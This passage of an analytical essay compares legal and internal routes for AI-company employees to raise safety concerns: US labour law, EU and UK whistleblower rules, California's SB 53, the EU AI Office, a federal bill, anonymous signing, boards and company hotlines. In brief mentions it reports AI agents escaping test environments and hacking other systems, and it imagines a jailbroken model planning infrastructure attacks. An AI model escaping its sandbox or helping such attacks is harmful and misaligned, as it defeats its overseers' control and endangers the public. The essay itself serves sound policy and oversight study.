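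Signatories' legal protection therefore depends a good deal on what the letter asks for. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies to drop gag agreements and stop punishing critics. These are terms of employment, so current staff who signed had a fairly strong claim to protection. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" has much less to do with anyone's job. The tester could strengthen her claim by asking for something on behalf of staff, such as a rule that no employee has to sign a test report they believe is false. She would have to make the request in earnest, because one sentence about working conditions in a two-page letter about cyberattacks might not persuade the NLRB.

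Officials have some room to interpret the law generously. In 2021 the NLRB's San Francisco office concluded that Google had arguably broken it by firing three employees who had protested against the company's work with immigration agencies, even though their complaint was about a contract rather than pay or hours. Google later settled, so this interpretation was never properly tested.

The NLRB is becoming less favourable to workers. After the Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026, Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would reconsider many rulings favourable to unions. In September, it ended tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. This change hardly affects a letter that several people have spent weeks drafting,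 but later decisions might. Boyle's *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (2026) argues that the agency is also understaffed and has made complaints harder to submit.

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, among other powers. Courts have excluded managers who shape company policy as well. Many senior researchers lead teams, and a company could argue that they count as supervisors. Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment science at Anthropic, would probably fall outside the Act. This is awkward for organisers because the senior people whose names would impress readers most are the least likely to have legal protection.

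Even an ordinary employee can lose protection by being disloyal. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the firing of technicians at a Charlotte television station who were in a dispute with their employer. They had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court reasoned that they had attacked the company's product at a critical time and had not connected the attack to their working conditions.

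Mentioning the labor dispute doesn't always protect workers. Workers at some Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave, and put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The NLRB ruled for the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court decided that the posters were disloyal enough to justify the firings. An AI company would surely argue that a letter calling its new model dangerous was disloyal too. The signatories would do better to keep to facts they can support, explain how the danger affects their work, and avoid telling customers to stay away.

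State law fills some of the gaps. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, which might protect a letter asking legislators for stricter rules. The protection is less clear for a letter asking a company to delay a product.

### Public disclosure in the EU and the UK

European whistleblowing law deals with public disclosure directly, and it doesn't require any link to working conditions. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states have to write into their own legislation, protects a person who goes public in these circumstances:

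- She has already reported to a public authority, with or without telling her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because it could do irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

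Complaining only to her employer does not satisfy the first of these. She must also reasonably believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers. Since August 2026, those areas have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. "Breach" also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

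If a person meets the conditions and her employer then fires or demotes her, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, provided she reasonably believed she had to reveal the information to expose the breach.

In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 sets the rules. A worker can rely on a danger to anyone's health or safety without identifying a broken law. But to go public, she must reasonably believe that what she reveals is substantially true, must not be doing it for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must normally also meet one further condition, such as having already told her employer much the same thing or reasonably believing that her employer would punish her for reporting the problem. That further condition doesn't apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious".

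In Britain, the law can protect an employee who signs a public letter after complaining to her employer, whereas in the EU she must usually have tried an authority as well. The British rules are less predictable because a tribunal decides afterwards whether she acted reasonably, considering whom she told, how serious the danger was and whether she followed the company's own procedure. They also cover managers, whereas American labour law excludes supervisors.

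Most AI safety letters would face a different problem in Britain, where the law protects disclosures of information and tribunals have refused to protect allegations with no facts behind them. A letter stating that AI companies are taking unacceptable risks might not count as a disclosure. One reporting that a model planned a working attack on a power grid in nine out of ten tests would probably count, but many employees would be more afraid to sign it. This is also the kind of detail that company lawyers most want to keep out of a letter.

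### One concern, two routes

Suppose the tester complains to her manager on 1 March, hears nothing, and learns that the company will release the model on 1 April. On 15 March she can either publish a letter with 20 colleagues or send the same facts to a public authority. Her protection depends on where she works.

| Place of work | Public letter | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Doubtful. Labour law may not cover a letter about public danger, and SB 53 does not cover letters to the public | Protected by SB 53 if she reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic, because assessing such risks is her job |
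| An EU country | Protected only if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if an authority would be useless or unsafe to approach | Protected at once if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| London | Probably protected if the letter gives facts and a tribunal finds it reasonable to have gone public | Protected if the authority is on the government's list and the matter falls within its remit |

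In the EU, if she reported to an authority on 15 March, it would normally have until June to respond, and the model would be out by then. To be protected if she went public sooner, she would have to argue that a model able to cripple critical infrastructure is an imminent or manifest danger. That seems a reasonable argument, but she could lose her job if a court disagreed.

UK law has the opposite weakness. The government did not design its list of regulators with frontier AI in mind, so an employee in London might struggle to find one whose remit clearly includes a model that plans cyberattacks. The law could protect her better for signing a public letter than for reporting to the wrong regulator, a result Parliament surely did not intend.

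The tester's 20 colleagues may be less protected than she is. In San Francisco, SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a designer who signs because they believe her. In Britain, a colleague who has never raised the matter internally may not be able to rely on the tester's complaint. Before publishing the letter, each colleague should send the company a dated complaint in their own name.

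### Signing without a name

Because these protections are patchy, many people prefer to sign anonymously. Organisers still have to check that each anonymous signatory works at the company. They often send a code to her work email address, which she types into a form. They may instead ask for a photograph of her staff badge or have a colleague vouch for her. Signatories have to trust the organisers to delete this evidence afterwards and publish only the number of anonymous signatories or a line such as "anonymous, current OpenAI employee".

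Each method of verifying that a signatory works at the company leaves traces. The company runs the email system, so it can look up who received a message from the letter's website. A badge photograph is safer if the signatory takes and sends it on her own phone, but it identifies her to the organisers, and someone could steal their records or get a court order for them.

*How to Leak a Secret*, a 2001 paper by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, describes the ring signature, which solves part of this problem. Each member of a group has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key, which only she knows. The signer combines her private key with everyone's public keys. Readers can then confirm that somebody in the group signed, but nobody, including the person who runs the website, can work out who. Later versions also reveal whether the same person has signed twice. The method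 requires a list of public keys for the company's staff, which few companies would help their critics compile.

The details in a letter can reveal who wrote it, however well the signatures are hidden. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 40 can read the cyberattack results and six attended the meeting at which an executive dismissed those results. A letter that only expresses concern about safeguards could have come from any of the 1,000. The company has 40 suspects if the letter cites the results, and six if it quotes the executive. Each added detail makes the letter more convincing to outsiders but also makes its writers easier to identify.

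Events at the Federal Emergency Management Agency suggest that anonymity can protect signatories. There are no reports that anyone there punished those who withheld their names, although the current employees who signed by name spent months on leave. Press reports described the employees who wrote the SpaceX letter as anonymous, but they had posted it on the company's own system, and an internal investigation identified them within days.

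Anonymity also makes a letter less persuasive. Even if organisers verify that a signatory works at OpenAI, readers don't know whether she tests models or sells subscriptions. Organisers could add job titles, but "senior researcher, safety team" may describe only a dozen people, which would make her easier to identify. A mixture of named and anonymous signatories, as in the "Right to Warn" letter, is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the named ones know who the others are and will vouch for them.

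Signing anonymously can also make a retaliation case harder to win. An employee generally has to show that her employer knew, or at least suspected, that she had signed. If the company fires an anonymous signatory and denies knowing that she signed, she must first prove that it had identified her. The EU directive protects people who speak anonymously and whose identity later comes out, but it can't help someone whose employer has identified her and never admits it.

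## Do regulators, legislators and courts do better?

An authority can force a company to hand over evidence and punish it, which an open letter cannot do. But no authority is publicly known to have penalised a frontier AI company because of an employee's safety report. The main protections for such reports took effect only in 2026. The clearest success so far came from officials using much older charity laws.

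### What an authority can do, and what it needs

If the tester goes to a regulator instead of publishing a letter, she can hand over her cyberattack results, which her contract would probably stop her from publishing. The regulator can then demand other evidence, such as test logs she never saw and executives' emails about what to tell the public. If the company misreported the results, the regulator may be able to fine it or make it fix the model. The law may also forbid the company to punish her.

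A regulator can do all this only if it has jurisdiction over the company. The SpaceX engineers waited more than three years to learn that the labour board had no jurisdiction over theirs. A regulator also usually needs a rule that the company has broken. Its staff must be able to tell a serious test result from a trivial one, and to notice if the company reruns the test under easier conditions. Its leaders must be willing to confront a rich company that politicians may regard as a national asset. If each of these four conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 24%.

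### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Any employee of a frontier developer may report a breach of the law itself, such as the company hiding a serious incident. Only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows how many people count as covered. The term might cover a few specialists or everyone who works on information security. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models in tests.

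The danger has to pass the law's threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage in a single incident, and it must come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A model that might kill hundreds of people a few at a time may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI says that a model that carries out an enormous cyberattack on a person's instructions does not qualify either.

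This could be a serious problem for the tester. Her model attacks infrastructure after somebody has jailbroken it, so the company could argue that a person is directing the attack. She could reply that the model plans and carries out the attack by itself once asked, but a court might disagree.

She is better protected if she reports that the company misreported its test results than if she reports that the model is dangerous. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so if her company's framework promises strong safeguards against cyberattacks, releasing the model with weak ones may also be a breach. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

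Under SB 53, an employee can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over her or the problem. "Federal authority" might not include members of Congress. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless the company has broken a law, so SB 53 could fully protect an employee who gives a warning that nobody has the power to follow up.

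If the company fires her, the law helps her considerably in court. According to the text on FindLaw, she has to show only that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the firing will frighten her colleagues. The state can also fine the company for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

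The law requires a large developer to send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel, and to show directors the reports every quarter. Alex Turner's emails to Google's policy staff went unanswered for weeks. If a covered employee uses the channel and hears nothing for a month, they can at least report a breach of the law.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors and board members as well. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the removal of these protections to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he couldn't recall the details.

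The law protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophe, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it says the law offers no protection before harm occurs. Its comparison with aviation and the railways is a stronger criticism, because any employee or contractor in those industries can report any safety hazard. New York relies on a general state law for its AI workers, which can protect someone who reports a serious danger even if it threatens only one person.

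### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it, and that should include contractors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the Office should tell them, within the usual three to six months, what it has done.

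EU whistleblower law has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so people who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely mainly on confidentiality. On the same day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

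The Office may be slow to use these powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company. These might solve a problem quietly, but the person who reported it could wait months before seeing any change. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had themselves disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so the investigations would be little evidence of whether the whistleblower tool works.

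An employee in San Francisco can use the tool too, because the AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. But EU law probably can't stop a Californian employer from firing her, so her main protection would be anonymity.

Neither the Commission nor California is known to have published figures on how many people have reported AI concerns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose programme is much older, received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from just two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year. Awards usually follow tips from several years earlier, so the two figures can't be combined into a success rate, but an AI regulator should probably expect many reports that lead to no action.

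### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect people who report either of two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.
- An "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

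A reasonable belief would be enough to qualify for protection under the bill, which covers current and former employees and contractors. They could go to a regulator, the police, their managers or any member of Congress. The bill would ban blacklisting as well as dismissal. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if no final decision came within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first, as SpaceX tried to do with its engineers.

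*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but criticises the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which might make the tester prove both that the model is dangerous and that the company's response was inadequate. Her company responded with safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and its lawyers would surely call that response appropriate.

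The bill also doesn't make clear whether lost pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer on that pay who is out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if it covered only her salary, but more than $1.1 million if it included her shares. Unlike California law, the bill would also give her no right to a temporary order protecting her job while she waited.

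Narrow definitions have weakened a whistleblower law before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The US labour department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, often because the person worked for a subsidiary, and Congress had to amend the law in 2010. S. 1792 could similarly fail to protect researchers at independent organisations that test AI models. They might see that a developer had misreported their results, but they don't work for the developer.

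The proposal was still awaiting a vote in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft also from June, includes a section on AI whistleblowers.

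In September, senators were negotiating a broader law that would make AI companies show that they take reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

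A federal power to block releases would help the tester more than any job protection, since she wants to stop a release. But if Congress overrode SB 53, Californian employees could lose the rules that they can now report companies for breaking. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition supported S. 1792 but urged Congress never to trade whistleblower protection for an override of state law.

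### What insiders have achieved by these routes

Unlike most AI safety complaints, the July 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements could rely on a clear rule. Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal to impede anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, even if no employee was deterred. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and seek its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also had a close precedent from 2023, when the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over agreements that made departing staff give up such awards.

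Yet no penalty against OpenAI is publicly known. The SEC investigates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, lost interest or is still investigating. Grassley did write to Sam Altman about the agreements in 2024, the year before he introduced his bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The "Right to Warn" letter lacked this kind of detail. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and compulsory testing by outsiders before and after a model's release.

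Eight months later, S. 1792 included a category for this kind of security lapse. One of its sponsors, Josh Hawley, had helped lead the hearing. Saunders may have influenced the bill, although senators already had many reasons to worry about foreign theft of AI technology. Congress has been slow to go further. Of the AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, only one had become law by early August 2026, and it deals with intimate images published without consent.

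Insiders have also written to judges through amicus briefs, which people who are not parties to a case submit to influence it. A judge is free to ignore an amicus brief, just as a company is free to ignore an open letter, but a ruling that adopts the brief's argument binds the parties.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was planning to end its non-profit's control over its business. The former staff argued that this control was central to the company's mission, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

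OpenAI did this without a court order. The company said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. In October 2025 both officials let a revised restructuring go ahead, with conditions about safety. They had jurisdiction, a settled body of law and apparently the will to use it. The brief may have given them arguments, as may the open letter to California's attorney general signed by nine former employees, but neither document would have been a threat to OpenAI by itself.

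In March 2026, hours after Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting the company, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI.

In August, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still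 stood in mid-November. Neither decision seems to have depended on competitiveness, so the brief probably made little difference to the result.

### Are letters and regulation rivals?

The routes differ so much that none is best on every count.

| Route | Speed | Confidentiality | Enforceability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Days, once people agree on a text | Signatories can hide their names, but the text is public | None | Any company, and any danger |
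| California's attorney general | No deadline | SB 53 doesn't guarantee it | Up to $1 million per violation, if the company broke a rule | Frontier developers with staff in California |
| EU AI Office | Reply in three months, sometimes six | Anonymous inbox | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; limits on sales | Any developer offering general-purpose models in the EU |
| SEC | Often years | Private, and anonymous through a lawyer | Fines, and awards for some tipsters | Breaches of securities law |
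| Congress | Months for a hearing, years for a law | Staff can meet people privately, but most hearings are public | Can demand documents but not impose fines | Every US company, if a law passes |
| Amicus brief | Hours to weeks | Usually public | None, unless the court agrees | One case |

Some evidence suggests that letters help to create laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the June 2024 warning by AI employees when it announced that 22 groups had endorsed S. 1792, and Saunders had attached the full text of the "Right to Warn" letter to his testimony. If the bill passes, an employee with a similar worry could take her evidence to a senator instead of writing a letter. A letter can also pressure an authority that has ignored a private complaint.

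However, public support for a bill may fade before its text is final. In three days, changes to definitions removed much of SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, and few people outside the negotiations would have noticed the changes. An open letter about the meaning of "covered employee" seems unlikely to attract hundreds of engineers' signatures.

Letters can also get in the way of an investigation. If 20 employees announce that they have seen alarming test results, executives know what a regulator will ask for before it asks. That gives them time to prepare their explanations, and somebody may delete records. US law on fraud against the government reduces this danger by requiring anyone who sues under it to file the case in secret. The case stays secret for at least 60 days so that officials can investigate before the company finds out. No AI investigation is known to have suffered because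 of a letter, but the public might never hear about it if one had.

Publicity may also make a company more stubborn. Executives who have told reporters that a model is safe will find it embarrassing to accept a regulator's finding that it isn't, whereas after a private enquiry they could fix the model and say nothing. A quiet fix would suit the tester but be worse for everyone else, since other companies might have the same flaw and never learn of it. An authority can also ignore a private complaint without anyone noticing, as may have happened with the complaint about OpenAI.

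The tester could avoid some of these problems by reporting first and publishing a letter only if the authority has done nothing by a date she sets in advance. This works if the release is six months away. If it is two weeks away, no authority in the table is likely to act in time, and she may want to report and publish at the same time. In California, the company could then claim that it fired her for the letter, which SB 53 doesn't protect, and not for the report, which it does. The company would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence, but she would be out of work during the case unless the judge granted her temporary relief.

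## Do boards and internal hotlines do better?

On paper, the board is the best audience for the tester's concerns. If her company will release its model in two weeks, no authority is likely to act in time, but the directors could delay the release the same afternoon. They can read her cyberattack results without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. They can also question the executives who misreported those results, and replace them if the answers are bad enough.

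### What limits a board

Directors are mostly part-time, and they learn about the company mainly from the executives they oversee. If the executives leave the tester's results out of the board papers, the directors probably won't know to ask for them. Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the weak point of even a well-designed company, because the people running the company often suppress failures. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the problems long before outsiders did.

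The law also limits how far directors may put safety first. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of an ordinary corporation must serve "the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects. The limit on ordinary boards is looser in practice because courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith. Such a board can delay a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too, but it would have more trouble defending a delay that protected only other people.

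Delaying a launch also costs money, because computing bills continue and the company may have promised delivery to customers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Directors who learn of these costs only in the week of the release may feel they have no choice but to go ahead.

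### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had fewer of these problems than most. It belonged to a non-profit, its directors owed their duty to the company's mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Some of the reasons for that phrase concerned safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them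 in a hallway. According to VentureBeat, Toner has said the board did not know about ChatGPT before its release.

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in May 2026, Toner testified that there had been "no single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member at the time, confirmed that he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told the court he was honest and trustworthy.

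None of this amounts to a warning that a particular model was dangerous. The day after the firing, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo quoted by Fortune (2023) that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. A law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board reached much the same view in March 2024, blaming a breakdown in trust. But trust and safety are hard to separate. If directors can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety approvals, they can't oversee safety, even if the current model is harmless.

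The directors explained almost none of this at the time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them and thought the whole thing was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Investors discussed threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. Nadella offered to hire Altman and everyone else at OpenAI.

On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman came back. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

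### Why that letter worked

This is the most successful letter in the history of AI companies, judged by whether the disputed decision changed. The threat to leave was believable because the signatories had so little to lose by leaving. One of the richest companies in the world had offered all of them jobs, so nobody had to worry about leaving alone. Staying looked riskier, since their OpenAI shares might be worth nothing if the company fell apart. Alex Turner feared that Google would break up a group of protesters by buying off a few of them, but OpenAI's non-profit board faced hostile investors and had nothing to offer the signatories.

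The letter was only part of the reason Altman returned. Microsoft and the other investors also wanted him back, and without Microsoft's offer the threat would have been much weaker. It is unclear how many signatories thought the board was wrong. Sutskever signed, although he had written the memo and voted for the dismissal. He testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have signed because everyone around them had, and with 700 names on the list, not signing would have been conspicuous.

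The letter targeted OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put safety ahead of money. Its signatories accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". They meant this as criticism, but the statement could be true for a charity whose purpose is to make AI safe. A board that can never risk the company can't credibly threaten to stop a release.

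So staff can use the leverage that worries executives against safety as easily as for it. Staff at a frontier AI company are well placed to notice a bad decision, but they also own shares, and a long delay might cost each of them a lot of money. The directors' mistake may have been to act without giving staff any reasons. No one knows whether 750 people would have signed the letter if they had read Sutskever's memo first.

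### Where a report goes at OpenAI

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, made up largely of directors. Altman sat on it until that September. The committee can halt a release under the terms on which state officials accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask those officials to change the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing.

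An employee's report doesn't go straight to this committee. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns during their normal work first, though they can go to the Compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line at any time. The next step depends on how Compliance classifies the report.

If a concern is about misconduct, such as a broken law, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee normally gets an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a review with no stated deadline, which the policy expressly distinguishes from a formal investigation. Reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's committee "as appropriate", or conclude that the right people have already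 decided.

The tester could easily lose under this second procedure, because her executives had the authority to release the model and had seen the test results. A reviewer could find the process sound without asking whether the safeguards work. A complaint that the company had misstated the results to the public would be easier to pursue, since that may break the law and would count as misconduct. Complaints about honesty are also easier to pursue under California's SB 53.

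For catastrophic risks, that law's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors make up for some of what the policy lacks, but a quarterly report could come too late to affect a release that is two weeks away.

### Where it goes at Anthropic

Anthropic lists three internal channels: an alert system for emergencies, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for testing its models and deciding which safeguards they need.

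According to AIWI, anonymous reports go through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the same framework, this officer and the chief executive decide whether a model's risk assessment is adequate. An employee who thinks an assessment is wrong may therefore be complaining to one of the two people who approved it. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board instead, but a disagreement with the officer's judgement may not count as a report about conduct.

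In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). The informal route should help people who aren't sure what the rules require. The rules themselves may be the bigger difficulty, because it is hard to report a breach of a rule that sets no numerical threshold. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack such thresholds and don't make clear who decides.

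### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three publish much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found only fragments of a public policy at Google DeepMind, whose staff are covered by the code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet. Meta's code of conduct mentioned a whistleblowing policy, and the company had an integrity line. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI confirmed that it had a policy and said the policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees.

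| Company | Who receives a safety report | Anonymous? | Outcomes published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance, which decides whether directors hear of it | Yes, and reviewers can reply | No |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Not published in full | SB 53 requires it for catastrophic risks; few details published | No |
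| Meta | An integrity line; a channel for AI risks was still a draft in June 2026 | SB 53 requires it for catastrophic risks; few details published | No |
| xAI | Not published | SB 53 requires it for catastrophic risks; no details published | No |

Whistleblowing policies can differ in these ways and still score about the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, while Meta got 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Of the top three, only OpenAI had published its full policy at that point, so their similar scores partly reflect what the companies told the Institute about themselves.

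### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic has tried hardest to design a board that could resist commercial pressure. It gave the power to elect a majority of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says it did this because public benefit status lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public.

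The Trust has few direct powers over a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. One important exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of such a report and veto the company's choice of reviewer. A review would give them information beyond Anthropic's own briefings.

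Even the Trust's majority has been less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026. Four belonged to the Trust, but one of those was empty, so the Trust's three directors faced three others, including the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. He could therefore have won a vote about delaying his own product with only the votes of the three directors the Trust had not chosen.

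The trustees may also lack expertise in AI safety. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The tester would have to explain to the trustees why a safeguard that blocks 95% of attacks may still be useless against someone who can try a thousand times. They could surely understand this, but they might not think to ask about it.

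### What the stock-market listing adds

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its employees gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which staff at Alphabet and Meta have had for years. An employee who reasonably suspects fraud against shareholders can report it to a manager, a federal agency or Congress, and if the company punishes her for it, it can't force the dispute into private arbitration. The company's audit committee must also take anonymous complaints from staff, but only about accounting and auditing.

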